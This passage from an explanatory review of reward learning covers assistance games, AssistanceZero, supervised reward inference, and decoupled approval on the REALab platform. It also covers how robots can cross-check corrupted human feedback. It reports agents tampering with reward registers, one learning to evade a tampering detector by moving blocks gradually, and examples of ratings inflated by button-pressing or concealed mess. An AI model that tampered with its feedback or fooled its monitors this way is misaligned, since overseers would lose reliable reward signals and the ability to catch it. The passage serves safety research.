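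| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is 2, so the overall average is 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking, which gives 1 on average, and to wait only with modern code. She then approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75, although she can no longer stop legacy code on version 2.0.

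If the assistant knows nothing useful that she doesn't, it can always wait without loss. But Garber and colleagues find cases where the assistant waits less often when she learns more. In a variant with three versions, she first sees only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2, and the assistant always waits. When she sees the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control. Her new information lets the two combine their decisions better, and the best combination uses the request for approval as a signal about the type of code.

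If the assistant can tell the human everything it knows, it doesn't need to act without her, but giving it a limited set of messages can make it wait for her less often. Giving her better information can even lower the payoff if she doesn't realise that a request for approval carries information. In all these games, her approval or refusal takes effect exactly as she gives it, so modelling an assistant that mistook "off" for "on" would require a different game.

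### An assistant trained on a model of people

Most of the games so far are small enough to solve by hand. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a much larger one, in which it helps a person build a house in the block-building game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The pair earns 1 point for each correct block placed or removed and loses 1 for each mistake.

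AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. To look ahead while helping a person build a house, the assistant needs to predict her next action and the block that belongs in each position, so its neural network learns to predict both. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had to learn prediction and action together from the score. The best version of PPO built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27%.

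The assistant's training depends on a simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human with real players. After five minutes, real players had finished 42% of the house. The two models that only maximised reward had finished at least 96%, while models that only imitated people's recorded actions had finished between 13% and 18%. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which had finished 44% and also predicted people's actions well.

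They then tested three assistants with this simulated human. One predicted the human's next action and carried it out when confident, much as code-completion tools do. Another started from the same network and learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
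| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built a house alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Some noticed that it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

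The game gives this assistant the exact position of every block and a complete record of both players' actions, so it doesn't have to deal with sensory corruption. The humans are also well informed, since the blueprint shows them what to build. In a physical house, a robot that generalised so readily from one correction could do a lot of damage if it misread that correction.

### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

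In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict the reward of any state from behaviour, using examples from tasks where the true reward is already known. They therefore don't need to write down a model of the human. This is another answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards provide information that behaviour alone does not.

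Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the prediction for each state approaches its average true reward over all the tasks that could have produced the observed behaviour. A robot that maximises this prediction approaches the best result possible given that behaviour. The guarantee requires correct reward labels that cover all the states, a network able to represent the right answer, and training that finds it. The behaviour the robot observes in use must also come from the same distribution as the behaviour in its training data.

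In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, but the demonstrations only showed reaching towards that place without touching the object. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means no progress, the method scored 0.82. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and standard imitation methods scored 0 or less. The method also worked well when demonstrators consistently aimed at the wrong spot, as long as the goal's location could be inferred from that spot.

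The method needed a lot of data. These results came from 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a harder version of the task, where the demonstrations circled around a wrong position, the method scored 0.78 with this much data but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. When the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the robot learned to exploit these errors.

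Unlike AssistanceZero, this method doesn't need accurate observations of behaviour, provided that the errors are the same in training and in use. If glare in the sunroom always swapped beckoning and waving away, a network trained on data from the same camera in that room would learn to interpret the swapped gestures correctly. If glare made every gesture look like beckoning, the images would carry no information about what the owner wanted. A network trained on owners who wanted the robot there 40% of the time would then keep its estimate at 40%, whereas the robot described earlier became 87% certain. The guarantee no longer holds if the glare first appears after training. The method also requires the true rewards of the training tasks, which the simulator supplied in these experiments.

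## Which other data can check what human behaviour suggests?

In the two-state example, the robot can't tell whether its camera is faulty or the human really prefers state 2. The probability it assigns to a fault stays at 0.1 however long it watches her, so it needs evidence that doesn't come through that camera. Everitt and colleagues point out that people learn their values from several sources, including pleasure and pain, what they see others do, stories, and their parents' opinions of all sorts of situations.

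### A second opinion in the two-state example

Suppose the robot asks a friend of the human which state she prefers. The friend is right 95% of the time, whichever state it is, and answers "state 1". If the camera is faulty, the human does prefer state 1, and the friend had a 95% chance of giving this answer. If the camera works, the friend had only a 5% chance of giving it. The robot's belief in the fault therefore rises to

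(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

and the robot moves to state 1.

If a friend is right 80% of the time, their answer raises the robot's belief in a fault from 0.1 to only 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, so the robot stays in state 2. One answer can make a fault more likely than not only if the friend is right more than 90% of the time.

Two such friends can do better together. If they make their mistakes independently and both name state 1, the belief rises to

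(0.1 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²) = 0.64

But both friends may be repeating what the same neighbour told them. Then the second answer is certain to match the first, so it adds no evidence and the belief stays at 0.31.

The table also gives the robot's chance of ending up in the right state, first averaged over its initial beliefs and then for the case where the camera really is faulty.

| Answers available | Belief in the fault if every answer is "state 1" | Chance of choosing the right state | Same chance if the camera is faulty |
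|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 90% | 0% |
| One, 95% reliable | 0.68 | 95% | 95% |
| One, 80% reliable | 0.31 | 90% | 0% |
| Two, 80% reliable, independent errors | 0.64 | 93% | 64% |
| Two, 80% reliable, same errors | 0.31 | 90% | 0% |

Real sources often share some of their errors. If the second friend just repeats the first friend's answer half of the time, two answers of "state 1" raise the robot's belief in that state to 0.40, which isn't enough to change what the robot does. If there is a 5% chance that a false rumour has reversed everyone's answers, the belief can't rise above 0.68 however many people the robot asks. A single friend with 95% reliability would raise it to the same level.

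The answers must also be unaffected by the camera's fault. Suppose the first friend answers by holding up a card in state 2, and the fault that swaps the human's actions also swaps the cards. The robot then has a 5% chance of seeing "state 1" whether or not the camera is faulty, so its belief stays at 0.1 whatever the friend answers.

### Careful evaluations in a safe place

A reliable check on what human behaviour suggests usually takes someone's time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can do that after every training run. They suggest semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent is judged on all its steps or episodes (complete runs of the task) but sees its reward for only a small share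 of them. In the version that interests them most, the agent chooses which ones to ask about.

The rest of the time, the agent relies on signs that are easier to obtain. It might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the detailed evaluation, and later that visible dirt predicts it nearly as well. It also has to learn when these signs fail. Hiding a mess under the rug would please the user at first glance, but her reaction would then no longer predict the detailed evaluation. Amodei and colleagues expect the agent to avoid this, since it benefits from having easily obtained signs that it can rely on.

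This doesn't yet protect the household robot. If the robot receives the evaluation of the shower while standing in it, the broken sensor will turn the evaluation into a 1. Everitt and colleagues therefore have in mind a supervisor who evaluates other states once the robot is back in the laboratory. For every state the supervisor can judge, this meets the first requirement of Theorem 19, an observation from a safe state.

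The laboratory protects the supervisor's evaluation on its way to the robot, but if she is wrong about the shower, she will be wrong wherever the robot hears from her. She also needs to know what happened. If she judges the robot's visit to the sunroom from the robot's own video, the glare that misled the robot may mislead her too. Her evaluation and the robot's observations would then share a fault, as the friends with the same neighbour did. Footage from a separate camera would be a better check.

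Easily observed signs of the reward can also be misleading in situations that no careful evaluation has covered. Amodei and colleagues propose a test with Atari video games in which the agent sees its real reward only a few times and otherwise relies on the score on the screen. In one variant, the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one.

The main drawback of careful evaluations is the time they take the supervisor. Amodei and colleagues suggest starting with simple control tasks and showing the agent its reward in 10% of episodes. If a careful evaluation took two hours, covering 10% of 1,000 episodes would take 200 hours. Theorem 19 requires more, because a robot that relies on the laboratory alone needs an evaluation of every state. A robot that generalised from a few evaluated rooms to the others would need less of the supervisor's time, but the theorem wouldn't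 cover it.

### Stories about other situations

A robot can use stories to learn about places that neither it nor its owner has visited. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) argue that an agent should learn what people value because programmers can't list it all, and they suggest stories as a source.

Their system, Quixote, takes a collection of example stories about some activity, works out which events usually happen and in what order, and rewards an agent for behaving similarly. The agent learns whatever the stories leave out through reinforcement learning, and it can depart from them in unusual circumstances. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, tested Quixote in a simulated pharmacy where the agent has to obtain drugs. An agent rewarded only for having the drugs has no reason not to steal them, whereas stories about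 ordinary visits would include paying. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in a second paper called *Learning From Stories*, used a simulated bank robbery, with stories from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

Everitt and colleagues think that stories can meet the second requirement of Theorem 19, that the robot can observe each state's reward from more than 2q states. The robot can hear a story about any situation that words can describe, in any room where someone will tell it. If at most two rooms garble what the robot hears, it could listen in five rooms to a story about the shower and trust the version it hears in most of them.

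However, moving from room to room corrects only errors in hearing. If the story misrepresents the shower, the robot will hear the same falsehood in all five rooms. To catch this, the robot needs different storytellers, but their errors may not be independent. Many of them may leave out the same dull precautions or make the same crime look glamorous. The robot also has to turn each story into rewards, and a mistake in that step would affect every story.

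Everitt and colleagues imagine a robot that finds a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness. Under their assumptions, it could discount these stories because those from other places would contradict them, but it wouldn't hear the others if it never left.

In *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, a report by the Atlanta radio station WABE, Harrison says that teaching values by demonstration or critique would take people a lot of work, while stories are plentiful. That is true in general, but the bank robbery experiment used stories that people had been paid to write. Everitt and colleagues also expect agents that learn from stories or laboratory evaluations to be harder to build than CIRL agents. They think both kinds would usually find the true reward, based on the theorem and informal reasoning about where the evidence would come from, but they didn't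 test either.

### Ratings of actions the agent didn't take

Evaluations and stories tell a robot about states that it isn't in. Decoupled approval, the method of Uesato and colleagues, tells it about actions that it doesn't take. In state s, the agent takes one action, a, and asks a person to rate another, k, which it drew independently from the same policy. It receives the rating δ(s, k) plus an error c(s′) that depends on s′, the state to which a leads. In the main version, the agent then adjusts its policy to make k more likely, by an amount proportional to the rating it received. (A negative rating makes k less likely.)

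The average adjustment is

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) · g(k)] + E[c(s′)] · E[g(k)]

where g(k) is the change in the policy's settings that makes k more likely. The first term on the right is the adjustment that correct ratings would produce. The error appears only in the second term, and it separates from g(k) because the agent chose k independently of the action that led to s′. The average of g(k) is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1 and the agent can't make every action more likely at once. The error therefore has no effect on average.

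Consider again the robot that can clean, which its owner rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. Let z be a number that rises as cleaning becomes more likely. When the robot is equally likely to choose either action, a rating of r for cleaning raises z by r/2, and a rating of r for pressing lowers it by r/2, apart from a fixed step size. With decoupling, the ratings average 6 and 5, and half the questions are about each action. The average change in z is therefore

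½ × 6/2 − ½ × 5/2 = 0.25

which is what the owner's true ratings of 1 and 0 would give. If the robot receives ratings of its own actions, the change is ½ × 1/2 − ½ × 10/2 = −2.25, and the robot learns to press the button.

The version based on Q-learning needs a correction. A robot that currently favours the button will often press it and often ask about it. Over the whole of training, questions about the button therefore tend to coincide with inflated ratings, although asking doesn't cause them. Uesato and colleagues remove this bias by giving more weight to answers to questions the agent seldom asks. They tested the correction on a problem with the same numbers as the cleaning example, running each method 100 times. With the correction, the agent favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling.

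Decoupled approval needs neither requirement of Theorem 19, but it assumes that the error in each state adds the same amount to every action's rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method may still work if the agent rarely tries actions that inflate their own ratings, but they haven't proved this.

### Feedback that the agent can move

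Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform without such a channel. The agent gets all its information about the task through simulated objects called registers. A register is usually a pair of blocks, and the distance between them represents a number. The agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block changes only the next reading, while moving the other changes every later reading too.

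The mathematical model behind the platform extends the CRMDP. The agent sends a question and receives an answer, which may be a reward, a rating or a demonstration of what to do. A corruption function may change the answer before it reaches the agent, so the model can also represent a camera that misreads a human's actions.

Uesato and colleagues ran their main experiments on this platform. In one task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if any reading was wrong by more than 10. The table shows the true reward alongside the tampering rates, some of which appeared earlier.

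| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard RL, reward from registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from ratings of its own actions | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Direct policy training from ratings of its own actions | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled direct policy training | 6% | 13.7 |

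The ratings produced most of the improvement over standard RL, even without decoupling. An agent that considers only the next rating has no reason to cross the room to a register. Agents that received ratings of their own actions collected apples until they happened to come near a register, then moved it. Decoupling mainly reduced this opportunistic tampering.

The tampering detector was a neural network that penalised the agent and ended the episode when it detected tampering. It stopped 98% of episodes with a standard agent that was new to it. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes.

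In a further test on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, the decoupled agent always earned at least 80% of what the simulated rater could earn, while the agent that received ratings of its own actions did so in 35% of them. But decoupling made little difference in a second apple-collecting task, where the researchers had trained the rater to mark tampering down. In that task, none of the agents that learned from ratings tampered in more than 3% of episodes.

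The same paper includes a small experiment that is closer to the sunroom case. Two agents learned by copying a demonstrator, whose actions reached them as numbers in a register. Both agents earned 14.0 when the numbers arrived through a secure channel instead. With the register, one earned about half that and the other about a quarter. Uesato and colleagues think the agents' random movements often knocked a register out of place, which shifted every number for the rest of the episode. A constant shift doesn't change which of two ratings is higher, but it turns the code for one action into the code for another. Kumar and colleagues report that an agent of this kind ignored the registers and showed no sign of tampering. Like the robot in the sunroom, these agents could learn from false demonstrations without trying to falsify them. But they copied actions instead of inferring a reward, and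 the demonstrator was a trained network.

The ratings came from a network too, which had learned from the true reward. The agents trained for about 100 million steps. At one rating per second, a person would need more than three years without a break to rate every step. Other methods that learn from approval need far less feedback. Uesato and colleagues mention two that learned a bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But decoupling may make the rater's job harder, because she has to imagine the results of actions the agent never takes.

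### What to do when sources disagree

A second source of data can be useful even if every sensor works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that two sources together leave fewer possible reward functions than either does alone, if each can rule out reward functions that the other can't. In the corridor, the owner's walking doesn't reveal how much she values room 4, but a numerical evaluation of the rooms would. However, the paper finds that most sources from the same environment leave similar uncertainties about the reward.

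If one source of information about what a person wants is wrong, it may contradict another. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in to temptation. A robot that learns only from her words will be confident that she wants toast, and one that learns only from her behaviour will be equally confident that she wants cake.

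Under Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the two likelihoods. This works if its model of each source is correct, but can give absurd results otherwise. Suppose Alice's words have likelihoods of 0.9 if she wants toast, 0.1 if she wants pasta and 0.001 if she wants cake, while her behaviour has the same likelihoods with toast and cake swapped. The products are 0.0009 for toast, 0.01 for pasta and 0.0009 for cake. If the robot considered all three equally likely at first, it is now 85% sure that she wants pasta, which neither source suggested.

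Another common method adds the two reward functions together, which can also produce a compromise that neither source supports. In a second example, Alice says that she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. She can choose a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. Her statement implies that an hour is nine times as bad as a dollar, and her past bookings imply the reverse. Adding the two reward functions makes an hour and a dollar equally bad, so the assistant selects the five-hour flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would prefer the assistant to accept that Alice might want any of the four flights and ask her before it books.

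The paper's own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), keeps the robot uncertain in this way. It simulates an agent that follows the first source in some share of its attempts and the second source in the rest, then uses IRL to find a single reward function that would explain the mixed behaviour. Repeating this with different shares gives a range of reward functions. Following any of them provably earns at least as much true reward, on average, as following the worse of the two sources. In the two-state example, the worse source earns nothing, so this guarantee doesn't help. The robot would gain only by remaining unsure and asking again.

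MIRD assumes that the right behaviour lies somewhere between what the two sources recommend. A variant, MIRD-IF, allows for separate errors in each part of a reward function. Suppose one source gives cake a reward of 3, toast 0 and pasta 1, while the other gives cake 0, toast 3 and pasta 1. If both 3s are wrong, Alice wants pasta. In a simulated kitchen, making dough for cake or toast uses up the flour needed for pasta. A cautious robot should therefore leave the flour alone if it thinks both 3s may be wrong, but make dough if it trusts MIRD's assumption. The methods that allowed for separate errors left the flour alone, while MIRD did not. The tests used only this small kitchen, and the robot already knew how everything in it worked.

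This caution depends on the sources disagreeing. If both lead to the same behaviour, so does every reward function that MIRD produces, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem if both sources are wrong. Amodei and colleagues had similarly warned that combining several reward signals by taking their average or minimum may fail because some bad behaviour could raise them all together. Taking the minimum would let a laboratory evaluation of 0 cancel the shower sensor's false 1. For the language model that learned to write "python" in its answers, a second checker would have helped only if it didn't also approve everything containing that word.
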